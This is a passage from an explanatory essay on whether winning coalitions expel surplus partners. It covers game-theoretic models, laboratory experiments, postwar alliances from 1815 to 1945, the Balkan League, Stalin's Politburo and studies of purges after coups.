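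|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | all three stay |
| 58% | 3 and 4, or 4 and 5 | 3 and 4 expel 5 |
| 60% | 4 and 5 | 4 and 5 expel 3 |
| 65% | 3 and 5, or 4 and 5 | 3 and 5 expel 4 |
| 70% | 4 and 5 | 4 and 5 expel 3 |
| 80% | none | all three stay |

At a 60% threshold, for example, player 5 cannot expel player 4 once the two are alone, because it has only 56% of their combined power. Player 4 therefore has nothing to fear from player 5, and together they have 75% of the coalition's power, enough to expel player 3. Intermediate thresholds make some pairs safe but still let those pairs expel the third member. Only a threshold of 75% or more prevents any pair from expelling the third.

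A strong member can also reassure a weaker one by giving up some of its own power. Polborn and Polborn mention a 2019 extension of the theory by Fan, in which players can destroy part of their power to make themselves credible partners. Suppose player 4 disbands a quarter of its forces, so that it and player 3 each have a power of 3. Together they have 6 out of a total of 11, enough to expel player 5, and neither can then expel the other. Each ends up with half of the spoils, up from 33% for player 4 and 25% for player 3. Player 4's disarmament removes the threat to player 3 that had been protecting player 5.

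### When the excluded keep their votes or members think only one step ahead

Fear of being next protects surplus partners only if expelled members lose their power. If players 3 and 4 shut player 5 out of government but player 5 keeps its 5 votes in parliament, player 4 has only 4 of the 12 votes and cannot govern without player 3, so the pair is safe. Under proportional sharing, players 3 and 4 also prefer each other to player 5, so if player 5 cannot offer side payments, the small coalition that Riker expected forms and lasts.

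In a legislature, the winners can safely shut a party out because its seats still protect the weaker winner from its partner, but removing a member of a junta takes away that protection. Egorov and Sonin describe their theory as a sharp departure from theories of democratic coalitions, whose members can form and dissolve alliances indefinitely.

Winners can also take some of a victim's resources without removing it. In a model by Niou and Ordeshook that Polborn and Polborn discuss, coalitions can redistribute outsiders' resources, and the only stable arrangement is for one player to control exactly half of the total. Neither that player nor the rest combined can then overpower the other side.

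The theory also requires members to think more than one step ahead. If expelled members lose their power but the remaining ones consider only their share after the next expulsion, players 3 and 4 expel player 5, player 4 then expels player 3, and one ruler is left, as Tullock conjectured. Under simple majority rule, the same happens in any group whose members have unequal power, because the others always have a majority without the weakest member in a group of three or more, and the stronger member of a pair has a majority alone.

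The survivor is not necessarily the member who was strongest at the start. If short-sighted players always form the minimum winning coalition, the group with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 loses player 20 first, then player 10, then player 5. Player 4 finally expels player 3 and rules alone. Player 20 would have kept nearly half of the spoils if the others had thought further ahead.

*An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions* tested how far ahead people look in a laboratory game based on these rules. Players with different amounts of power proposed coalitions and voted on them. A proposal passed if the players who voted yes had more than half of the current coalition's power, and only members of the new coalition played on. The game ended when one player was left, when two players accepted a coalition containing only themselves, or when everyone still in the game had made a proposal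 and none had passed. When several players remained at the end, they divided a pot of money in proportion to their power.

According to the experiment's summary, players behaved rationally when forming coalitions, especially when they knew that many of their opponents were playing short-sightedly from the outset. Over time they also learned to play more strategically and came closer to what the theory predicts for players who look ahead. This supports the theory but suggests that people need practice, and members of a real junta have fewer chances to learn from an expulsion that goes wrong for them.

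### When the stronger side can lose

In the theory of Acemoglu and colleagues, a group with a majority always wins. In Polborn and Polborn's model, a side of strength a beats a side of strength d with probability a<sup>m</sup>/(a<sup>m</sup> + d<sup>m</sup>), where m measures how decisive strength is. A player of strength 5 fighting one of strength 4 wins 56% of the time if m is 1, 61% if m is 2 and 71% if m is 4. As m grows, the stronger side becomes almost certain to win, and the model approaches that of Acemoglu and colleagues.

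In the model, three players share the spoils in proportion to their power as long as they stay at peace. Players who lose a fight lose everything, and the last remaining player takes all the spoils. Players cannot commit to keeping the peace later or pay others to leave them alone. They care only about their expected share, so they value a 40% chance of winning everything the same as a certain 40% of the spoils.

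If m is above 1, two surviving players always fight. In a pair with player 4, player 5 has 56% of the power and would get 56% of the spoils in peace. With m at 2, it has a 61% chance of taking everything by fighting, so it attacks. Both members of a winning pair know this in advance, but the weaker one now has a real chance of winning the second fight, and that chance may be worth more than its share in peace.

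With powers of 3, 4 and 5 and m = 2, players 4 and 5 both gain by attacking player 3. Their combined strength is 9 against 3, so they win with probability 81/90, or 90%. Player 4 then beats player 5 with probability 16/41, or 39%. Its chance of taking all the spoils is therefore 35%, slightly more than the 33% share it would have received in peace. Player 5's chance is 55%, compared with a peaceful share of 42%. The table gives the expected shares for every possible alliance.

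| | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stay at peace | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 and 4 attack 5 | 24% | 42% | 34% |
| 3 and 5 attack 4 | 21% | 20% | 59% |
| 4 and 5 attack 3 | 10% | 35% | 55% |

Player 4 would rather attack player 5 with player 3's help, but that would leave player 3 slightly worse off than peace. Only an alliance between players 4 and 5 makes both partners better off. That alliance attacks player 3, the weakest, whom players 4 and 5 would protect if the stronger side always won.

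The comparison with peace assumes that a player who refuses a proposal will be left alone. Polborn and Polborn point out that this may be wrong. If player 3 expects player 4 to turn to player 5 after a refusal, it must choose between 24% as player 4's ally and 10% as the victim, so it accepts, and player 4 gets the partner it prefers. Here the fear of being next breaks up the coalition, because player 3 attacks to avoid being attacked.

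When strength matters more, the weaker partner has less reason to join. With m at 4, players 4 and 5 would beat player 3 almost 99% of the time, but player 4 would then beat player 5 only 29% of the time. Player 4 refuses because its overall chance would be 29%, below the 33% it has in peace. For these three players, the alliance of 4 and 5 is attractive to both when m is between 1 and about 2.8.

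With m at 2, player 4 raises its expected share by less than two percentage points and accepts a 65% chance of losing everything. A player who disliked risk even slightly would refuse. Polborn and Polborn acknowledge that risk aversion probably makes peace more stable, since a cautious player might well prefer 45% of the spoils for certain to a 60% chance of all of them. The players in their model ignore risk, so attacks look more attractive to them than they would to most people who could die in a failed purge.

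Nearly equal partners behave very differently in the two models. Suppose three players have powers of 99, 100 and 101. If the stronger side always wins, they are safe together, because the weaker member of any pair would lose the next fight and so refuses to join. If m is 2, any pair beats the third player about 80% of the time and then fights on almost even terms. Each member of the pair can expect about 40% instead of a third, so all three possible alliances are attractive. The weaker partner refuses in every case only when m reaches about 70, at which point a player with a 1% advantage in power wins two fights out of three. Three nearly equal partners are therefore safe only if tiny differences in strength usually decide who wins.

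### When one member can start a fight alone

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that expulsion requires a sufficiently powerful group to agree on it. Polborn and Polborn also allow one player to attack another without anyone else's agreement. The third player can then join either side, or stand aside and fight the winner afterwards.

This makes the group unsafe even when no two players would agree in advance to attack the third. When m is 4, none of players 3, 4 and 5 can find a willing ally. But if player 4 attacks player 5 anyway, player 3 can no longer choose peace, because whoever wins will attack it. If player 3 stands aside, it will probably face player 5, and its chance of surviving is 15%. If it joins player 4, the two win 79% of the time, and player 3 then has a 24% chance against player 4, so its overall chance of surviving is 19%. Joining player 5 would give it only an 11% chance.

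Player 3 therefore joins player 4, although it would have preferred the 25% it had before the fighting began. Player 4 has a 60% chance of ending up with everything, compared with its peacetime share of 33%. Polborn and Polborn prove more generally that if the three players have different strengths, the strongest has less than half of the total power, and m is high enough, the middle player attacks the strongest and the weakest joins in. The middle player benefits from being the less dangerous of the two opponents the weakest might face in the final fight.

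If m is 3, player 3 does very slightly better by standing aside when players 4 and 5 fight. Player 4 then has no reason to attack, but player 5 does, since it has a 54% chance of beating player 4 and then player 3. Players 3, 4 and 5 are therefore unsafe at each of these values of m, though the attacker and the victim change. If m is below 1, the stronger side's chance of winning is less than its share of the total strength. The weakest of any three players then gains by attacking both of the others, who fight separately.

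Polborn and Polborn conclude that three players rarely stay at peace. By their account, peace requires clear differences in strength and an intermediate m, and almost no distribution of power is stable when m is above 20. They also show that specifying the order in which players may propose alliances or attack cannot make more distributions stable, as long as everyone gets at least one chance to act.

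Peace may be even rarer than they report. They give powers of 1, 4 and 5 with m at 2.2 as a stable case, but player 5 would gain by attacking player 4. Player 1 does best to stand aside, because joining either side would mean surviving two fights instead of one. Player 5 then has a 60% chance of beating both opponents in turn, more than the 50% it gets in peace.

The results also depend on the model's assumption that a player who wins a fight is exactly as strong as before. Theorists have studied three-way duels, called *truels*, in which winning leaves a player more exposed. The players shoot in turn, and a player who kills one opponent becomes the only target of the other. If all three are good shots, each has reason not to fire. A junta member whose troops are exhausted after a purge may be similarly exposed, while one who has taken over the victim's troops may be much stronger. Polborn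 and Polborn leave both possibilities to later work.

Making fights destructive does not protect everyone. Polborn and Polborn return to the players with powers of 1, 4 and 5 and suppose that every battle destroys part of the spoils, and destroys more when the two sides are closely matched. A fight between players 4 and 5 would destroy 38% of the spoils, so they would keep the peace if they were alone. A fight between players 5 and 1 would destroy only 3%. Player 5 therefore attacks player 1 and wins 97% of the time. Player 4 can stand aside because it knows that player 5 won't attack it next. Player 5 can expect 52% of the original spoils and player 4 about 44%, compared with 50% and 40% before.

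## Whether victorious war alliances shed partners

Allied states, like the members of a junta, have no court to enforce their promises. They also have to offer something in return for one another's help. Wolford reports in *The Politics of Military Coalitions* that about 40% of the interstate wars of the past two centuries involved military cooperation between states. Partners might receive money, influence over the spoils, reparations or a say in how the coalition fights and negotiates. Much of this compensation is due after the war, when the state that promised it no longer needs the help.

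### Why Riker expected the winners to quarrel

Riker reasoned from total wars, in which the winners remove the losers as independent players. During such a war, the alliance can gain whatever the enemy loses. After victory, the alliance includes every remaining player. Since a coalition of everyone is worth nothing in a zero-sum game, a winner can then gain only at the expense of another winner. Riker also assumed that the winners would keep their "zero-sum habits of thought" for some time after the fighting stopped, and would therefore reject a coalition of the whole and start to quarrel.

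Suppose players with powers of 3, 4 and 5 have destroyed their enemy and divided its land in proportion to their power. They can keep what they hold indefinitely, and all three can become richer by trading and rebuilding. The two weaker players gain by attacking the strongest only if they value its land more than what they would lose in another war. Riker's argument therefore depends heavily on his assumption about habits of thought. It also requires the enemy to be gone, since a defeated state that recovers can become a threat or an ally.

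Riker studied the settlements after the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars and concluded that "the winning coalitions of total war do not long survive victory". Balance-of-power theorists reason similarly, expecting allies to see one another as threats and quarrel over who gains more once the common enemy has fallen. Davis examined the same three settlements and two smaller ones in *Victims of Success?*, a report for a NATO research fellowship. He found that only the break-up of 1945 resembled what these theorists predict, and that it did so imperfectly.

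### The settlements of 1815, 1918 and 1945

Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia defeated Napoleon in 1814. *The rise of the great power carve up* (Engelsberg Ideas) recounts that they had agreed the outlines of a peace before the Congress of Vienna met that autumn. They still disagreed about Poland and Saxony. Russia wanted most of Poland, and Prussia wanted all of Saxony. In January 1815, Britain and Austria signed a secret defensive treaty against Russia and Prussia with France, the country they had just beaten. This is the best evidence for Riker's reading of the case, because two of the winners had allied against the other two within a year of victory.

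But the split lasted only weeks. The powers reached a compromise in February, before Napoleon returned from Elba, and the four allies renewed their alliance in November. In 1818 they admitted France, which created a coalition of all the great powers, the kind that Riker considered worthless. It survived in some form until the Crimean War of the 1850s. *19th-Century International System* describes how Europe had almost no wars after 1815 and settled many problems through diplomacy. Slantchev argues that this can be explained without assuming that states' goals had changed. None of the four winners lost its place in the alliance. They had quarrelled over particular territories, and neither Russia nor Prussia was a minor ally whom the others were trying to drop.

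The coalition that won the First World War lost two of its largest members, but both left by their own choice. Russia made a separate peace in March 1918 after the Bolshevik revolution, and the US Senate refused to ratify the Treaty of Versailles. Italy came closer to being a surplus partner. Britain and France had promised it territory in a secret treaty of 1915 to bring it into the war. At the peace conference Italy's allies, led by the American president Woodrow Wilson, refused some of its claims, and the Italian delegation walked out for a time. The allies could impose terms on Germany without Italy, so they had little reason to give it everything Britain and France had promised. Italy remained one of the victors but gained less than it had expected.

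Some scholars also cite Britain and France as allies who fell out after 1918. The two countries disagreed about reparations, which the Allies had set at 132 billion gold marks. Britain wanted to ease the payments so that the European economy could recover, while France wanted to enforce them. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, Britain did nothing to stop them. Davis argues that a government worried about French dominance would have reacted strongly. The dispute ended with the Dawes Plan of 1924, which rescheduled the payments, and the Locarno agreements of 1925, in which Germany accepted its border with France. Both countries still regarded Germany as the main danger, so Riker's condition that the loser be removed did not hold.

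The alliance of 1945 broke up, with the United States and Britain on one side and the Soviet Union on the other. The Soviet Union had the largest army in Europe, so it was a rival to its partners rather than a surplus member. The winners also divided the spoils, splitting Germany into occupation zones, and each side kept what its armies held. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt had offered the Soviet Union gains in East Asia if it entered the war against Japan. His offer resembles the extra insurance that Riker expected leaders to seek when they were unsure of winning. Japan surrendered within a week of the Soviet attack, but the United States had also dropped two atomic bombs, and historians still disagree about how much the Soviet entry mattered.

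Size alone does not easily explain why Britain sided with the United States after the Second World War, even though the Soviet army was much closer. Proportional sharing and balance-of-power theory both imply that the weakest of three winners should join the weaker of the other two, which in this case was the Soviet Union.

Davis thinks the decisive quarrel was over how to govern Eastern Europe. American officials were willing to accept Soviet influence over its foreign policy, but not communist governments imposed without free elections. He doubts that the alliance would have broken up in the same way if the Soviet Union had been a liberal democracy. Nobody can test that, and the allies had the same ideological differences while they were fighting together, but his account explains why those differences mattered more once the common enemy was gone. Both sides then recruited from the losers,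 and within ten years of the war West Germany was in NATO and East Germany was in the Warsaw Pact.

### How often former partners fight each other

Phillips and Wolford (2021), in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, counted 26 coalitions that had won wars since 1815. In 12 of them (46%), at least two members later went to war with each other. Without a comparison to similar states that had not been allies, this doesn't show that winning together makes war more likely, because states often fight alongside their neighbours, and neighbours have more to fight about.

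The count also measures something different from expulsion, because a war between two former partners may begin decades after the victory and have nothing to do with its spoils. Italy and Japan were on the winning side in 1918 and went to war with Britain in 1940 and 1941 respectively. If such late wars count, the coalition of 1918 is one of the 12, even though Britain and France stayed on good terms. Larger coalitions also have more chances to qualify, because one war between any two members is enough, and a coalition of ten has 45 pairs compared with three in a coalition of three.

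Davis's definition is much narrower. He counts a falling-out only if allies start to balance against one another, or fail to divide the spoils because each fears that the other will gain more. This matters for the two smaller coalitions in his study. After the Crimean War, Britain, France and Austria signed a treaty in April 1856 to defend the peace settlement. France was at war with Austria three years later, but Davis treats the coalition as one that survived its victory.

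Prussia and Austria together took the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark in 1864. In August 1865 they divided the administration, with Prussia running Schleswig and Austria running Holstein, and in 1866 they fought each other. Davis argues that the real issue was which of them would dominate a united Germany, not the spoils. That is a fair account of the motives, but the alliance still broke down soon after its victory. Prussia won the war of 1866, annexed both duchies and excluded Austria from German affairs. Of the great-power cases, this is the closest to an expulsion, although Austria was one of only two partners and the main obstacle to Prussian leadership.

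In Phillips and Wolford's model, the allies' relative power is changing, and a partner that is growing stronger cannot commit to honouring today's division of the spoils. For example, suppose two equally strong winners, A and B, hold territory that yields 100 a year for ten years, and from next year A will have 80% of their combined power. A war between them would give one side all the remaining income, and each side's chance of winning would equal its share of power. For simplicity, the war itself costs nothing.

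If B attacks now, it has an even chance of winning 1,000, which is worth 500. If it waits, it gets at most 100 this year. From next year, fighting would give it only a 20% chance of the remaining 900, worth 180, and A would have no reason to offer more than that. Waiting is therefore worth at most 280, so B attacks. A would promise B half the income for all ten years, but nothing would force A to keep the promise once it was stronger.

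A dangerous enemy can remove this incentive. Suppose the defeated state would have a 75% chance of taking everything back if A and B fought each other. Attacking now would be worth only 125 to B. Attacking next year would be worth 45, so A would have to offer B at least 45 then. If A also gives B all of this year's 100, waiting is worth 145, and B keeps the peace. The enemy protects the weaker partner because both winners would lose too much if they fought and the enemy recovered.

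The statistical results in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* fit this reasoning. Phillips and Wolford found that shifts of power within a coalition were associated with a higher probability of war between former partners, but only if the defeated side was not too powerful. Their sample of 26 coalitions is small, and the winners partly decide how powerful the loser remains. In 1815, for example, Tsar Alexander opposed dismembering France partly because he thought a continuing French threat would discourage Austria and Prussia from pursuing independent policies. Allies who want to stay together may therefore spare the enemy, in which case a strong loser is partly a sign of their good relations.

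One of Davis's objections is that an alliance's collapse years or even decades after a victory cannot be blamed on the victory without a mechanism that explains the delay. In the model, shifting power explains it, because a division that suits everyone at the peace conference may no longer do so after one partner has grown stronger. But then the later change in power causes the collapse, and the coalition might be stable without it.

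NATO is the best-known recent alliance to outlast its original purpose. After the Soviet collapse, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz called it "a disappearing thing", and many others expected it to drift apart. Instead it grew from 16 members in 1991 to 32 by 2024. It may have lasted because it did more than prepare for one enemy, its members had similar political systems, and Russia kept a large nuclear arsenal. But its survival is weak evidence against Riker, because the Cold War ended without the total war that his argument assumes.

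### The Balkan League

Davis studied only coalitions of great powers, which excludes the Balkan League, a clear case of winners fighting over the spoils almost at once. Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro formed the League in 1912 through a series of treaties and attacked the Ottoman Empire that October. By the time they signed a peace treaty on 30 May 1913, they had taken almost all of the empire's European territory. Serbian and Greek troops had occupied most of Macedonia while the Bulgarian army fought mainly in Thrace, farther east.

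Serbia had agreed in 1912 that much of Macedonia would go to Bulgaria. It had also expected to gain an Adriatic coastline, but the great powers created an independent Albania there, so Serbia kept the Macedonian land as compensation. On 1 June 1913, Serbia and Greece signed an alliance to defend their gains against Bulgaria. Bulgaria attacked both on 29 June.

Bulgaria was the League's strongest member. It fielded about 500,000 men in the second war, roughly as many as its three former partners combined (348,000 for Serbia, 118,000 for Greece and 13,000 for Montenegro). But Romania, which had stayed out of the first war, invaded with more than 400,000 men, and the Ottoman Empire sent at least 200,000 to recover what it had lost. Bulgaria now had less than a third of the troops involved and was beaten within six weeks. Serbia and Greece kept most of Macedonia, Romania took Southern Dobruja,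 and the Ottomans regained eastern Thrace.

Serbia and Greece, the two weaker winners, combined against Bulgaria, the strongest, as players 3 and 4 do against player 5 under proportional sharing. They gained by keeping land that Bulgaria claimed. However, they did not start the war; they withheld a share of the spoils and prepared to defend it. Italy's allies similarly later withheld part of what they had promised, but Bulgaria, unlike Italy, had an army large enough to make fighting for its share seem worthwhile.

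The outcome also fits poorly with the idea that victory removes the loser. The winners could ignore the weakened Ottoman Empire while they quarrelled, but it was still strong enough to gain when they fought each other. A theory in which expelled members lose their power for good predicts that Serbia would then turn on Greece, the weaker of the two. Instead their alliance remained in force until 1924, although Greece did not come to Serbia's aid when Bulgaria attacked again in 1915. Like a party that leaves a cabinet but keeps its seats in parliament, Bulgaria had lost territory but kept its state and army. It wanted the land back, and its hostility gave Serbia and Greece a reason to stay together.

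### Former allies in the laboratory

In cases like this one, it is hard to know whether a disputed division of the spoils caused the war or merely reflected an older rivalry. Experimenters can avoid the problem by choosing the division themselves. Ke, Konrad and Morath had 282 participants at the University of Munich play for a prize of 450 tokens, worth 10 euros (*Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, working paper 2013, journal article 2015). Players A and B formed an alliance against player C. All three chose how many tokens to spend, and each side's chance of winning equalled its share of the total spending.

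If the alliance won, A and B each chose whether to split the prize or fight for all of it. If both chose to split it, they did, and if both chose to fight, they played a second contest against each other. If they disagreed, the second contest took place 90% of the time. Everyone played 24 rounds in the same role, with partners changing from round to round.

Players who care only about money should never fight. In the second contest, each would spend 112.5 tokens for an even chance of winning 450, an expected gain of 112.5. An equal split gives each of them 225, and even a 30% share is worth 135.

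Ke and colleagues compared four versions of the game. In the first, a peaceful split gave the partners equal shares. In the second, it gave one partner 70% and the other 30%, assigned by a random draw after the alliance won. The other two kept the equal split but asked A and B to state, before the contest with C, whether they intended to split or fight. These non-binding statements were secret in one version and public in the other. The table shows the results, with the alliance's victory rate calculated from the number of rounds that reached the second stage.

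| Version | Rounds won by the alliance | Players who chose to fight | Victories followed by a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 48% | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| 70/30 split | 42% | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| Equal split, secret statements | 49% | 16.8% | 27.5% |
| Equal split, public statements | 46% | 14.4% | 25.4% |

The unequal split more than doubled the rate of fighting. Players offered the 30% share were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose a fight than players in the equal version, while those offered 70% were about 11 points less likely. Fighting was a bad choice financially. Former allies spent an average of 165 tokens each in the second contest, or 73% of the prize between them, so each could expect to gain only about 60 tokens. Players who fought rather than accept the small share gave up a guaranteed 135 tokens, so many of them evidently cared about more than their own earnings.

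Players were also roughly 10 percentage points more likely to choose a fight if they had spent 100 tokens more than their partner against C. Fights were more intense when the partners' contributions had been more unequal. Bulgaria had a similar grievance in 1913, since its army had done much of the fighting against the Ottomans while its allies occupied the land it had expected to receive.

The prospect of a later fight weakened the alliance from the start. Partners each spent roughly 54 tokens against C in the equal version and about 17 fewer in the 70/30 version. States that expect to quarrel over the spoils may also hold back, although a state that might lose its independence has much stronger reasons to contribute than a student playing for a few euros.

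The experiment tests whether allies fight over spoils, but it cannot show whether winners expel surplus partners. The alliance had only two partners, so no majority could form to expel a third, and neither partner could have fought C alone without losing the other's contribution. The experiment does show that resentment over how the spoils are divided can break up an alliance even when everyone would earn more from peace. Riker's argument does not cover such cases, because it assumes that winners turn on one another to gain.

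Promises of peace made little difference. In the public version, players said they intended to split in 89% of statements, compared with 81% in the secret version, but fights were about as common as when players made no statements. Of the players whose later choice contradicted their public statement, 69% had promised to split and then chose to fight. When a partner publicly said they intended to fight, however, players spent about 31 tokens less against C.

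In an earlier experiment, reported in *Brothers in Arms*, Ke, Konrad and Morath found that solidarity between allies could fade quickly once the outside enemy was gone. According to the Max Planck Society's summary, *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window (2012)*, former allies fought each other even harder than strangers did. The summary recommends that allies agree on a division before the war. The later results suggest that the terms of that agreement matter more than having one. Even an equal division, known to both partners in advance, ended in a fight after nearly a quarter of victories.

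## What juntas, revolutionary leaderships and rebel fronts do after they win

Bulgaria kept its state and its army after losing to its former allies in 1913. An expelled member of a junta or a revolutionary leadership usually has nothing comparable to fall back on, so these groups offer the most direct test of whether winners get rid of partners they don't need.

### The Soviet Politburo after Lenin

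The Politburo was the committee that ran the Communist Party and, through it, the Soviet state. Lenin died in January 1924 without an agreed successor, and that June the party chose the Politburo's seven full members. Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army through the civil war, looked like the strongest of them. Grigory Zinoviev, Lev Kamenev and Joseph Stalin had already combined against him, and he lost control of the army in January 1925.

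Zinoviev and Kamenev then turned against Stalin, who controlled party appointments as general secretary. Stalin defeated them at the party congress of December 1925 with the support of Nikolai Bukharin, Alexei Rykov and Mikhail Tomsky. Zinoviev and Kamenev allied with Trotsky too late, and by October 1926 all three had lost their Politburo seats. In 1928 Stalin fell out with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky over the forced seizure of grain from peasants, and by the end of 1930 they had lost their seats too.

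| Member in June 1924 | Lost full membership | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Kamenev | January 1926 | Executed in 1936 |
| Zinoviev | July 1926 | Executed in 1936 |
| Trotsky | October 1926 | Murdered in Mexico in 1940 |
| Bukharin | November 1929 | Executed in 1938 |
| Tomsky | July 1930 | Killed himself in 1936 |
| Rykov | December 1930 | Executed in 1938 |
| Stalin | – | Died in office in 1953 |

Stalin's rise looks like an example of Tullock's conjecture that juntas shrink until one man rules. Each set of partners helped Stalin remove the one before and then became his next target. According to Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, members who look ahead should refuse to help remove others, and seven nearly equal members should all be safe. Bukharin saw the danger only in July 1928. He then secretly warned Kamenev, whose defeat he had supported, that Stalin changed his policies to suit whichever rival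 he wanted to remove.

Short-sightedness is one explanation. Another is that the theory treats each member's power as fixed, while Stalin's grew every year as he filled the party with his own appointees. A partner who correctly judged in 1925 that Stalin could not rule alone would have been wrong to think so by 1929.

Stalin replaced the men he removed with others who owed him their careers, and the Politburo grew from seven full members in June 1924 to nine in January 1926 and ten in July 1930. If he had wanted a larger share of the spoils, as Riker's argument assumes, he would have left the seats empty. He seems instead to have wanted partners who could not challenge him.

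Dependence on Stalin gave those partners only limited protection. Five of the ten people who were full Politburo members in July 1930 still had their seats at the end of 1939. Acemoglu and colleagues count 40 members appointed between 1919 and 1952, of whom 12 were alive in 1952. Their total seems to include candidate members, who had no vote, and not all of the other 28 were victims of purges. Lenin, Mikhail Kalinin and Andrei Zhdanov, for example, died of illness.

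### Why Stalin's successors stopped killing one another

Within four months of Stalin's death in March 1953, his colleagues arrested Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the security police, and they executed him that December. The theory's example of players with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 is meant to illustrate this case. Egorov and Sonin assign the power of 10 to Beria and the three smallest powers to Nikita Khrushchev, Georgy Malenkov and Nikolai Bulganin, who should then have been safe together.

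Malenkov lost the premiership in February 1955. In June 1957 he joined Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich in trying to remove Khrushchev, with Bulganin's support. They had a majority in the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, but Khrushchev appealed to the larger Central Committee and won. Bulganin lost the premiership the following year. Khrushchev had gained power since becoming head of the party in September 1953, so the outcome does not contradict the theory. But nobody measured these men's power independently, and a theorist who assigns the numbers after the event can fit almost any result. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) call the example "stylized" in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*.

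The losers of 1957 lost their offices but kept their lives, and so did Khrushchev when his colleagues removed him in 1964. Egorov and Sonin model the choice between killing a defeated rival and sparing him. A winner who kills his rival faces no challenge for a while, whereas a rival who survives may come back. But a ruler who has executed people is more dangerous to spare, so the next winner has more reason to execute him. Either practice, killing losers or sparing them, can therefore sustain itself. Soviet leaders appear to have moved from killing to sparing after Beria.

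Milder punishment for expelled members should make surplus partners less secure in their posts. A member who risks nothing worse than a job running a power station, as happened to Malenkov, has less to fear from being expelled next and so less reason to protect a threatened colleague.

### Why rulers want few essential supporters and many replacements

Stalin's habit of replacing partners instead of just dropping them fits *selectorate theory*, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues set out in 2003. The *selectorate* is everyone who could be among a ruler's supporters. The ruler needs the support of only some of them. In Egorov and Sonin's summary, supporters stay loyal because they can't be sure of a place in a challenger's coalition.

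In a simplified version, a ruler has 100 to spend each year and needs 10 supporters out of 100 eligible people, and everyone values income a year from now at 80% of income today. A challenger can offer 10 defectors the whole budget this year, or 10 each, but then picks a permanent coalition in which each defector has only a 10% chance of a place. For a current supporter who receives x every year, staying is worth 5x and defecting is worth 10 plus 0.4x. The ruler can therefore keep supporters loyal by paying them about 2.2 each, or 22 in total, and has 78 left.

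If the ruler needed 50 supporters instead of 10, each would accept about 0.7, but the total bill would rise to 33. So a ruler prefers to need few supporters, and those who remain each earn more when there are fewer of them. This agrees with Riker. But the bill also rises to 33 if the ruler needs 10 supporters and only 20 people are eligible, because defectors then have an even chance of keeping a place. Supporters therefore want a small pool of replacements, while the ruler wants a large one.

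A ruler who follows this reasoning can gain by needing fewer supporters and by making each one easier to replace. The theory treats supporters as interchangeable, however, so it doesn't predict which ones a ruler will expel. It also leaves out that a ruler who drops people freely may find it hard to recruit. Egorov and Sonin describe a model by Roger Myerson in which potential lieutenants will not back a leader unless he accepts limits on his authority, since otherwise they could not rely on being paid afterwards.

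### Purging while the officers are weak

A ruler who dismisses a powerful officer risks provoking the coup he is trying to prevent. In 1999 the Pakistani prime minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and lost power to him within hours. Sudduth (2016) argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that rulers purge when a coup is temporarily unlikely to succeed.

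Suppose officers would have a 10% chance of overthrowing the ruler this year and a 30% chance next year. A purge takes time to work, so it lowers only next year's chance. The ruler can cut that from 30% to 10% without provoking a coup, because the officers would do no better by striking now. Weak rulers need a purge most but are least able to carry one out. If the chances were 40% this year and 30% next year, for example, the officers would strike at once, with or without a purge.

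Sudduth argues that a successful coup gives the new ruler an opportunity to purge. It shows everyone that he has enough armed support to take power, so officers who dislike him expect to find few allies. The coup becomes weaker evidence of his support as time passes. She tested the idea on 438 authoritarian leaders in 111 countries between 1969 and 2003, using news reports to identify purges of military officers and of the civilians in charge of the security forces. Purges occurred in 320 of 3,200 leader-years.

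Leaders who came to power in a coup faced their lowest risk of being overthrown at the start, and they purged most then. They were significantly more likely to purge than other leaders during roughly their first five years. Leaders who came to power by other means faced a high risk at the start and purged least then. Purges were also more likely, and reached higher ranks, when a leader's estimated risk of a coup fell below the country's usual level.

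The timing agrees with Riker's expectation that winners turn on their partners soon after victory, but Sudduth's explanation does not depend on surplus partners or shares of the spoils. Her data cannot easily separate the two explanations, because a successful coup both frightens potential opponents and leaves the new ruler with partners who expect a reward. The risk of a coup may also have been low in the early years partly because the leaders were purging. She did rule out the possibility that new rulers were only punishing the old regime. She excluded officers who had fought against the coup, and the result held when she also excluded those close to the previous government.

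### Whether purges remove the weak, the strong or the disloyal

Sudduth counted a dismissal only if the victim was popular with other members of the elite, opposed the ruler's policies or was suspected of plotting. Her data would omit the removal of a weak and harmless partner to save money, so her figures do not settle who gets purged.

Goldring and Matthews tracked 289 individual members of 32 ruling bodies, such as juntas and politburos, that came to power through regime-changing coups between 1948 and 2000. They counted members as purged only if the ruler expelled them from the ruling body and stripped them of every other powerful post, which happened to 31 people.

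| Members | Key plotters in the coup | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Military and security | 14 of 82 purged (17%) | 4 of 114 purged (4%) |
| Civilians | 1 of 9 purged (11%) | 12 of 84 purged (14%) |

The safest members were officers who had not played a major part in the coup. Goldring and Matthews argue that a ruler needs such officers against protests and foreign enemies, and has no particular reason to distrust them. Officers who helped lead the coup were also useful, but they were more dangerous and had a strong claim to share power. Allowing for differences between rulers and years, these coup leaders had an estimated 6% risk of being purged each year, compared with 0.5% for other officers. Civilians who had not led the coup faced a risk of about 5%, presumably because they were easy to remove.

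Purges thus fell both on people who could threaten the ruler and on people who had little means of resisting. The evidence is moderate. Goldring and Matthews chose the ruling bodies for variety and available records, not at random, and several lasted only days or weeks, which left little time for a purge. Some of the estimates only just reach statistical significance. Their earlier study, *To Purge or Not to Purge* (2021), similarly finds that dictators are more likely to purge members of the regime's first generation, who have more connections and a stronger bargaining position.

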